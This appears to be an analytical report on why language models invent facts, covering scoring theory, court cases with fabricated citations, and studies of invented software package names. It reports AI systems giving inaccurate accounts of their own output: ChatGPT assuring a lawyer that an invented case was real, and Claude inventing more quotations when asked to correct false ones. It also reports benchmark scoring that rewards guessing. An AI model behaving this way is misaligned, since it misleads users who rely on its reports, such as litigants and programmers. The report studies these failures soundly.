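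The theory's lower limit on hallucination is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of these facts indicates how many others the data lacks, just as a birdwatcher who has spotted many species only once has probably missed many others. Statisticians use the same reasoning to estimate what a sample leaves out. Text about birthdays normally contains a date, so a model that imitates such text produces a date even if the right one wasn't in its training data.

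The paper's comparison of generating statements with judging them leads to a formula. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges valid and how often those statements really occur. The paper argues that this gap is small after the first stage of training. A model that can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones misjudges nearly half the statements, so it should get nearly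 every date wrong when it generates them.

Later training can teach a model to decline, but the usual scoring works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks who wrote each of 100 papers. A model knows 80 of the answers, and its guesses about the other 20 are right a tenth of the time:

| What the model does when unsure | Right | Wrong | Usual score | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
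|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Guesses | 82 | 18 | 82 | 64 |

A developer who compares models by the usual score will prefer the one that gives 18 wrong author lists. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala proposed giving one point for a right answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong one. He called the work "entirely theoretical", so it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from benchmarks.

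Resampling should therefore expose guesses about an unknown birthday, since nothing favours a particular date. But it may miss a wrong guess that a famous name makes likely, as in the Karpathy example.

### When training rewards an invention

A guess might also become stable because training reinforces it. Atmakuru and Goyal studied this in six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which software samples several attempts at each question and adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Only the final answer determines success, so an attempt that correctly ends in "Mount Everest" is rewarded even if its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona.

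The researchers trained each model on 3,609 trivia questions and, in separate runs, on 3,609 questions about stories that it had read in earlier training. GPT-4.1-mini took false claims from the reasoning in rewarded attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own false claim among four options. The researchers put these questions to the model at nine points in its training. For comparison, they did the same with false claims from questions that the model never trained on. The table averages the results over the six models:

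| Source of the false claims | Chosen before the claim appeared | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewarded | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| Stories, never trained on | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| Trivia, rewarded | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| Trivia, never trained on | 42.1% | 42.0% |

Across both subjects, the models chose rewarded false claims 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with 0.17 points for the others. False claims from attempts with wrong final answers generally showed little increase or a decrease, which supports the view that the reward causes the effect. The increase was about the same whether or not the model had retracted the claim later in its reasoning. When "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

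The starting rates may matter more than the increases. On the story questions, the models already chose their own false claims almost three quarters of the time before any reward, compared with 25% for random choice. Much of the consistency in their errors therefore came from something other than the reward. The alternatives might also have been easy to reject, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote those for the story questions without seeing the story.

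If training does entrench an invention in a model, the invention's agreement score will rise, and more independent sessions won't expose it. But the effect measured here would be small. By the formula in the previous section, if the chance that one answer gives the false claim rose from 40% to 44%, the chance that two answers both give it would rise from 16% to about 19%.

Even that calculation assumes that free answers behave like multiple-choice answers, an assumption Atmakuru and Goyal caution against. They did find that the probability of generating the rewarded false claims also rose sharply, and this measure is closer to free answering. But they didn't compare repeated free answers or test invented papers, court cases or packages.

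An invented reference could become fixed in this way only if training rewarded text that contained it. This might happen when a grader checks an answer's conclusion but not the sources cited in the reasoning. It may be one reason models repeat some invented package names, as a later section discusses, but the study provides no direct evidence for that explanation.

A more direct test would ask a model who wrote each of a set of invented papers, in independent sessions, at several points during this kind of training. If the model gave the same false authors more consistently after training had rewarded text that named them, resampling would become less reliable for detecting those inventions.

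## Invented cases in court filings

A judge who finds a nonexistent case in a brief can make the lawyer explain under oath how it got there. Some of the resulting opinions describe in detail how lawyers with a lot to lose tried to check a model's output. Most other people who trust a chatbot's invented reference leave no record of how they checked it.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's two-year time limit.

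In his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel described how Schwartz then turned to ChatGPT. The firm's research service gave it limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it produced an argument but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

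Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on March 1. LoDuca read it for style and checked none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. Schwartz read this and thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

Castel couldn't find several of the cases either. In April, he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions and warned that he would otherwise dismiss the lawsuit. Schwartz put together copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca presented them as the decisions in a sworn affidavit.

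The best known of the six is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It has a discussion of the treaty, a docket number and a panel of three judges, but the docket number belongs to another case and one of the judges sits on a different court. The text begins with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later in another. The text stops without a conclusion.

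*Varghese* also cites at least four decisions that don't exist. With the six fake opinions, that makes ten, which would fit Charlotin's count of fabrications in *Mata*. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent and confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US case law.

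Nobody has established when Schwartz questioned ChatGPT. In May, he swore that it had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing the cases or the excerpts. In June, he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered the lawyers to send his opinion to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake decision. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers or the court raised it.

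### Why the questions didn't help

Schwartz's question about *Varghese* was a direct query, asked in a way that made a false "yes" likely. His follow-up referred to "the other cases you provided", which suggests he was still in the conversation that had produced them. Even in a new session, a "yes" would have been weak evidence that the case was real. GPT-3.5 later accepted most of the fake cases in Dahl and colleagues' experiment, and asking "Are you sure?" exposed only a minority of false claims in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

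The excerpts were much like answers to an indirect query, because anyone who had the decisions could have supplied their text, and they contained far more detail than a list of authors does. But Schwartz had only one version of each case, and he judged it by how it looked. He later explained that the cases had captions, judges from the right places, and facts and legal analysis "that sounded authentic". Language models are very good at imitating the form of a court opinion, so those features hardly distinguish a real case from an invented one.

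Comparing independent answers would have been a better test. Schwartz could have opened five new sessions and asked each time who wrote the *Varghese* opinion and what had happened to the plaintiff. The plaintiff's identity was inconsistent even within a single text, so five separate answers would probably have disagreed about him. It is too late to run this test now, because current models may well have learned about *Varghese* from news reports and later court decisions.

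The excerpts contained evidence of fabrication. Castel noted that reading just the opening passages of *Varghese* would have exposed it as inconsistent and nonsensical. The request for detail had therefore produced the kind of contradiction a cross-examiner looks for, but neither lawyer acted on it.

### The lookup that Schwartz explained away

Schwartz testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's citations on his firm's research service, but couldn't find *Varghese* when he entered its citation. His testimony doesn't establish whether he ran these searches before filing the brief or only before sending the excerpts. Either way, he sent the court material about *Varghese* without mentioning that he had failed to find the full decision.

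The lookup was right, but he trusted ChatGPT more. His explanations would have been reasonable for a single obscure ruling, since databases lack some unpublished decisions, but not for *Varghese*, which was cited to volume 925, page 1339 of the *Federal Reporter*, a printed series of appeals court decisions. That page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by another court. Finding a different case at the cited page is much stronger evidence that a case is invented than an empty search result.

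The number of missing cases was also strong evidence. If a database lacked one real case in ten and the gaps were independent, the chance of it lacking seven particular real cases would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Gaps aren't independent, because a database may lack all of a court's unpublished rulings. But the six invented decisions supposedly came from six different courts, so a single gap could not easily have explained their absence.

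### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a more recent case, claimed to have done much more checking than Schwartz, but he had relied on software to do it. In June 2025, he filed a brief for Affable Avenue, one of several businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over trademarks. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed that at least 13 of the cases it cited didn't exist. Eight others existed but didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted.

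MacMull listed the errors in an email and asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had lost access to some databases, and asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and reported the problem to Failla, the judge in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue* (2026). At a hearing in August, Failla referred to a quarter of Feldman's cases as hallucinations. He corrected her, saying it was "Fourteen out of 60 cited cases" (23%).

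Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a legal research service with some AI features, and had then put the brief through three rounds of AI review:

1. He ran some of the arguments through vLex.
2. He ran the citations through Paxton AI, another legal AI program.
3. He ran the brief "through AI to check again".

He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He blamed the automated review for inserting false citations, which he said he had mistaken for corrections.

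Failla found this account incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman hadn't verified them. The episode is poor evidence about vLex or Paxton AI, because nobody else knows what Feldman entered, what the programs returned or whether all three rounds took place.

Feldman's account still describes a bad procedure. Three automated reviews do little to catch invented cases if none of them compares the citations with an outside record. A model that reviews a citation with the whole brief in its input isn't independent of the brief, and three such models could pass the same plausible citation. If a program also changes citations, each round adds new text that someone has to check. Feldman had access to Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go.

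### A near match in a search engine

Feldman's later filings had similar problems. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and put a passage about them in quotation marks. The passage came from an article about the case on a law firm's website and does not appear in *Mata*.

While waiting for the hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, supposedly a federal trial court decision in Washington that an appeals court had upheld. One of its two citations leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about pet stores.

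Feldman defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search for "himmelstein consumer". The third result was a real case with almost the same name, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.*, and he argued that this proved the citation existed. But that case has a different citation and year, concerns credit reporting, and never mentions the New York consumer law he was writing about. The case he had meant to cite, which has nothing to do with Comcast, was the first result.

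A search engine returns its closest matches, so someone who wants to confirm a fabricated case name can often find a similar one. Searching for the full citation is a stricter test, because the case printed at that citation must match the name, court and year. Even a case that matches may be irrelevant to the argument, so the lawyer still has to read it.

On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the company lost without a decision on its defence. She had considered lighter penalties, but Feldman had kept filing false citations after she warned him. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

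On October 9, Failla awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Feldman has to pay this himself. Failla wrote that he had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly, according to Eslinger's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026).

### Asking Claude to correct its own quotations

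In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, a lawyer named Wilkins had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write a brief. A law clerk found invented quotations in the draft, and Wilkins pointed out the errors to Claude and told it to fix them. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff," Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. wrote, in an extract that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published as *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). Wilkins had filed the new version without reading it.

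Edwards found seven quotations that either weren't in the decisions cited or misrepresented them, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). On May 18, 2026, he fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. He credited Wilkins for his honesty, but found it hard to understand how someone who had just seen Claude invent quotations could rely on it to replace them.

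A model told that a quotation is false still has to generate the replacement the same way it generated the original, unless it can retrieve the decision. The correction may also make the user more confident, because the model appears to have dealt with the problem. The clerk had checked only the first draft, so the second needed its own check. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before he files a brief.

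### How one judge defined "fabricated"

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a 2026 decision from New York, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein had to decide which of a lawyer's many faulty citations to call fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* prints his definition. He left out three kinds of error:

- a case that exists and supports the argument, but isn't at the volume or page given
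- a correct citation with the wrong case name
- a real case on the right topic whose holding the lawyer completely mischaracterized

He counted a citation as fabricated if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the cited location and had nothing to do with the lawyer's argument.

The second part of this test checks more than whether a case with the cited name exists. *Varghese*, for example, cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as an appeals court decision about bankruptcy. A Supreme Court case has that name, but it is about damages and has a different citation. Someone who searched for the name alone would accept the *Zicherman* citation, whereas Gorenstein's test would count it as fabricated. The same is true of Feldman's *Himmelstein* citation, because the real Comcast case with almost the same name has a different citation and is unrelated to his argument.

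This seems sensible for court cases. A reader can still find a real case if its page number is wrong, but an unrelated case that happens to share the cited name is no source for the argument. However, someone has to judge whether the case is relevant, so software can't apply the test just by matching names and numbers.

The lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, claimed she had checked case names and citations against legal databases by hand. Gorenstein rejected this because a manual check would have immediately exposed each fabricated citation. Lindsay later suggested that AI features in LexisNexis might have produced the citations, but gave no details or examples. Gorenstein concluded that she had used some AI program without checking its output, and fined her $2,500.

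### How many filings contain invented material

Charlotin's database had about 1,600 entries from 35 countries in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. The United States accounted for 1,116 of them, or 70%, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59.

Those figures don't give the number of invented cases. The database also covers false quotations, plagiarized arguments and out-of-date advice, and it includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes it as a record of legal decisions, so a fake citation that no judge writes about will usually be missing from it.

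The true number of filings with invented material is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those that are noticed, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the usual databases.

The database also depends on volunteers to report cases, so some of the differences between countries may reflect where those volunteers are. Lee (2026), a barrister, keeps a separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 cases in October. Charlotin's count for Britain was 59 in June. New cases in the four months between the two counts might explain part of the gap, but Lee also includes suspected cases.

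The pace has increased. Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2023 and had 1,600 entries after 38 months, an average of about 42 a month. On March 31, 2026 alone, US courts issued 17 decisions that mentioned suspected hallucinations. Some of the increase may have come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for fake citations. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so neither Charlotin's count nor Lee's can be used to calculate the share of those briefs that contain an invented case.

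### What courts require

In US federal courts, most of these sanctions rest on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that they have made an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances and that the document's legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, to confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. Failla and Edwards both applied this standard.

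Requiring lawyers to read the cases they cite is stricter than requiring them to look the cases up. A lookup would have caught the 14 nonexistent cases in Feldman's brief, but catching the false quotations from real decisions required reading those decisions. Asking a model about a case, however cleverly, satisfies neither requirement. The judges in *Mata* and *Flycatcher* did not object to lawyers using AI for research, as long as the lawyers verified its output.

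Courts don't always penalize violations of Rule 11. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on October 2, 2026, a lawyer had cited one invented case, withdrew it when the other side objected, and admitted that he had used AI without checking the results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), reports that Judge Margo Brodie found a violation but imposed no sanction. Another judge had already warned the lawyer that he would face sanctions if it happened again.

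The outcomes in these five cases differ widely:

| Case | What the lawyer filed | What happened after the errors came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mercante* | One invented case | The lawyer withdrew it and admitted using AI | No sanction |
| *Brooks* | Seven false or misleading quotations | The lawyer took full responsibility | $1,000 and a course |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty* | Numerous invented cases | The lawyer gave no coherent explanation and filed more false citations | $2,500 |
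| *Mata* | Six invented cases | The lawyers stood by them and submitted fake texts | $5,000 |
| *Flycatcher* | 14 invented cases | The lawyer kept filing false citations | Default judgment and $38,877.59 |

The lawyers' conduct after someone objected seems to affect the penalty at least as much as the number of fake cases does, though five cases before five judges can't establish a rule. Some penalties are much larger. A federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and fees and called their case a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal.

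Appeals courts and state courts are dealing with the problem too. In February, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit wrote that a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief that contained unsupported quotations and citations. In New York's state courts, Kevins (2026) ruled in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* after a hearing on whether to sanction a defence lawyer. In a January ruling quoted by AFP, she wrote that such errors waste the other side's time and money and can damage the reputations of judges falsely named as authors.

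In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two sets of fake citations in *Ayinde v Haringey*, a leading decision outside the United States. A barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London council. In a separate claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done that research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

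The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so it covers the solicitor in the second case and would have covered LoDuca. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but didn't start contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

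### Legal research tools that search before answering

Many lawyers now use tools that search a legal database and add the results to a language model's input before it answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce the number of invented cases because the model can cite the retrieved decisions instead of relying on what it learned in training.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. These products have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

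For the 17% to 33% range, the researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that didn't support it. A tool could therefore cite only genuine decisions and still have a high rate.

One of their questions concerned a fictional judge. Such questions are difficult for a retrieval tool because a search based on similar wording returns the closest documents, even if none of them mentions the judge. The model then has real cases in its input and may attribute one to him. A search for Feldman's nonexistent Comcast case similarly returned a near match. A lookup can show that no such judge exists, but a retrieval tool does so only if its designers have made it reject poor matches.

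The benchmark result from Liu and colleagues is more encouraging. GPT-5 with search detected every nonexistent case, but part of the difference may come from the task. Checking a given citation means comparing it with a record, whereas answering an open legal question means finding the right decisions, understanding them and describing them accurately.

AFP reports that specialized legal tools appear more reliable than general chatbots in Charlotin's data, but still hallucinate. The database can't show how much more reliable they are, because it doesn't record how many lawyers use each tool without trouble. Checking that every cited case exists would not have flagged the brief in *Brooks*, where the decisions were real and the problem was in the quotations.

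## Invented software packages

Case-law databases have gaps, but a package registry lists every package its installer can fetch. Researchers can therefore check hundreds of thousands of model-generated package names against it. Unlike invented papers, invented packages often recur when a model receives the same coding request again.

### The 2024 study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models in *We Have a Package for You!*, which the USENIX Security Symposium published in 2025. Half of the coding requests came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

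Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, so the researchers mostly asked the models. Each model listed the packages its own code required and, separately, those that would help with the original request. The researchers also took package names from install commands, but these occurred in only 7% of the output. They counted a name as invented if it wasn't on the full lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 10, 2024.

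The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. They invented 205,474 different names. This rate averaged 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.6% in Python and 4.0% in JavaScript, and the smallest CodeLlama had the highest, 26% and 36%.

Most of the invented names weren't misspellings of real ones. Of the 76,489 names invented for Python, only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name, and 49% differed from every real name by at least six characters. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages. A question such as "Does this package exist?" therefore has to specify the registry.

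### Repeating the request

The researchers took 500 requests that had led a model to invent a package and sent each one ten more times. They ran this test in Python on four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The table shows how often the invented name came back. (The two middle rows are worked out from the paper's figure that 58% of names returned more than once.)

| Times the name came back in ten repeats | Share of invented names |
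|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | About 3% |
| Two to nine times | About 15% |
| Every time | 43% |

In Naser's audit of citations, a title that appeared in at least two of three runs usually matched a real work. But 43% of invented package names came back all ten times, so even a rule requiring a name to appear every time would not catch them.

On average, the open models invent 217 of every 1,000 package names, and about 93 of those would pass that rule. Even if all 783 real names passed too, nearly 11% of the names a user kept wouldn't exist. For the GPT models, the rule would lower this share from 5.2% to 2.3% at best. The researchers didn't repeat the test for real packages, so the study doesn't show how many of those the rule would reject.

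In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, and the paper gives no separate settings for the repeat test. If the researchers kept the low temperature, some of the perfect repetition behind the 43% may only reflect low randomness. But 39% of the names never came back, so something must have varied between runs.

Other results also suggest that an invented package is often the model's most probable answer rather than an unlucky draw. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to more probable tokens, the rate of invention rose slightly. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models in four programming languages. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average rate only from 29.7% to 25.6%. (For two of the models,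 the paper prints identical rates at both temperatures in every language, which is hard to believe. Without those two, the averages are 30.7% and 25.3%.)

A model can easily invent the same package name in separate sessions, probably because package names are short and describe what the package does. A request to turn bank statements into spreadsheets suggests two or three obvious words, and the programming language's naming conventions suggest how to join them. An invented paper title has many more plausible wordings, so it is less likely to be repeated.

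An indirect question might therefore separate real packages from invented ones better than repeating the request. It would have to be about something the name doesn't reveal, such as who maintains the package, because a model could answer "What does it do?" consistently from the name alone. Spracklen and colleagues didn't test such questions.

### Asking a model whether a package is real

They drew real and invented names at random from the models' output and asked each of the four models directly, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" Each model judged names it had produced and names from other models.

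| Model | Precision, own names | Recall, own names | Precision, others' names | Recall, others' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Three of the four models correctly judged more than 75% of the package names they had generated. CodeLlama classified most packages as valid whether or not they existed, much as GPT-3.5 did with court cases in Dahl and colleagues' study.

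Spracklen and colleagues infer that the models have an implicit understanding of their own error patterns. The last two columns are a reason to doubt this. GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama did slightly better on package names from other models than on their own, and DeepSeek did about equally well on both. A model that can recognize many real package names, or can tell when a name looks wrong, would produce the same results without any insight into its own errors.

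A model can recognize that a package is invented and still produce its name every time. The name only has to suit the task for the model to produce it, and the model may not evaluate whether the package exists until someone asks. This fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that producing a valid answer is harder than judging whether an answer is valid.

The accuracy figures look less impressive at realistic rates of invention. The paper doesn't make clear whether precision and recall refer to the real names, the invented names or an average of both, so this estimate assumes that GPT-4 Turbo judges 89% of each kind correctly. Of 1,000 Python packages that it names, about 36 are invented. It would reject 32 of those, along with 106 of the 964 real ones. The false discovery rate would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, but three quarters of the rejected packages would be real. In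 practice it would probably reject fewer real packages, because a large share of the packages a model names are famous and it should recognize those.

For these models, asking a yes-or-no question about whether a package exists looks more useful than repeating the request. This is partly because a model that gives the same invented name ten times out of ten can still answer "no" when asked directly whether the package exists.

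### Five newer models and the names they share

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same coding requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures in the paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replace all earlier ones. For that version, Churilov looked up every suspect name in the live registries, using two methods per registry on two different days. He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced the name.

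| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Invented, both languages | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all the packages a model mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest overall share of invented mentions but the lowest share of affected answers. It ran at minimal reasoning effort and gave no usable code for 31.5% of requests. An answer without code can't contain an invented package.

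Churilov concludes that these models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models no longer do much worse than commercial ones. The result for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, supports the conclusion about open models, though smaller ones may still invent packages often.

The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, while Churilov extracted names from the code. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

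The difference between languages has reversed since 2024, when JavaScript had the higher average rate. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's more varied ones. His method of collecting names may also contribute, because JavaScript imports normally use the package's own name, but Python imports often don't. Churilov corrected for about 1,150 common mismatches but acknowledges that rarer ones still count as inventions.

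The models invented 2,282 different package names. All five models invented 104 of these, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Those 104 names were under 5% of the total but accounted for 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages (2,699 of 6,363). Another 128 names were each invented by exactly four models.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence for packages than it was for papers in Naser's audit. A programmer who trusted any package that all five of Churilov's models had named would accept the invented names that come up most often. The figures overstate the risk for a single question, because they count a name as shared if each model produced it anywhere in about 40,000 answers, even in reply to different requests.

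In the 2024 results, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, but that figure counts each name once, however often it came up. It is less reassuring than it looks because a small set of shared names can account for a large part of what users see, as Churilov's results show.

Choosing a second model from another company doesn't reliably help either. Of the 1,005 names that DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.4-mini invented, both invented 344, or 34%. The overlap between the two Claude models was only about 18%.

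Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. One is shared training text. If tutorials and forum posts call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts, models from several companies can learn the same wrong name. The other is a naming pattern that models extend too far. Programs written with Ember, a JavaScript framework, correctly import `@ember/service`, which looks like a package name. But Ember supplies that code inside its main package, so there is nothing called `@ember/service` to install. (Outsiders can't register it, because the Ember organization owns every npm name that begins with `@ember/`.)

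He didn't test either explanation. If either is right, models agree on these names because they learned from the same text or the same pattern, and a sixth model would add little. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package. A model that has seen the real name many times might find the wrong one familiar, as with GPT-4's invented textbook.

This replication didn't include either of the two questioning tests from 2024, so it doesn't show how often the newer models repeat an invented name or how well they judge whether a name is invented.

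### Correct code that counted as an invention

Churilov's paper now reports 104 shared names. Earlier versions reported 127, which was wrong because his stored data give 139. Of the 35 names he has since removed, 26 came from correct code.

The confusion arises because Python code loads modules, while an installer fetches packages, and the two can have different names. For example, a programmer who wants Beautiful Soup, a popular tool for reading web pages, installs the package `beautifulsoup4`, but the code loads the module `bs4`. Software that reads the line `import bs4` and looks for a package called `bs4` is checking the wrong name, although it would find a package, because Beautiful Soup's developer registered `bs4` as a placeholder to keep squatters out. The 26 names were modules of other real packages, and the package lists that Churilov first used didn't contain those names.

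If a model tells the programmer to install the module's name, however, that is a real mistake even if the name is correct elsewhere in the code, because the installer fetches whatever someone has registered under that name. Churilov therefore still counts a module's name as invented if any model gave it as something to install.

The table shows what became of all 3,445 names, shared or not, that the earlier versions treated as invented.

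| What the name turned out to be | Names |
|---|---|
| An invented package | 2,282 |
| Debris from reading the code, such as part of a file path | 696 |
| A name that the registry's rules forbid | 231 |
| A package that already existed when the model named it | 161 |
| A module of a real package | 54 |
| Unclear | 21 |

After the new check, a third of the names labelled as invented no longer counted as inventions, and each model's invention rate fell by about a fifth. Module names made up less than 2% of the full list but 19% of the list that all five models shared. This makes sense, because models are especially likely to agree on correct code. This kind of labelling mistake therefore distorts studies of agreement between models the most.

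Python's standard-library modules, such as `math`, can cause a similar mistake because they come with Python and aren't on PyPI. When Djire and colleagues counted such modules as invented, their rates of invented Python packages rose by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on how the models generated their answers. They conclude that earlier studies overstated the problem. But Churilov found no standard-library modules among his earlier candidates, so the mistake doesn't affect every study.

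*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) may contain the largest errors of this kind. The researchers used software to extract 48,494 references to crates, as packages are called in the Rust language, from code written by six models. They found that 22% matched no known crate. But 45% of those unmatched names belonged to real modules, which the researchers attribute to models using part of the standard library without importing it first. Excluding these names lowers the rate to about 12%.

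Even 12% may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent "invented crates" are ordinary Rust types with the same stray letter in front, apparently left over from a tab character. Another of the paper's examples looks like a placeholder name for a type defined in the same file. The software that read the code probably made these errors, not the models.

An error in the extraction software would affect large and small models alike, so it might also explain the study's most surprising result, that the rate hardly depended on the model's size or the temperature. The rate was 20.4% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 20.1% for one with 32 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little Rust for extra size to help. In Djire and colleagues' experiment, where models listed packages directly, Rust rates ranged from 18.5% to 63.1%.

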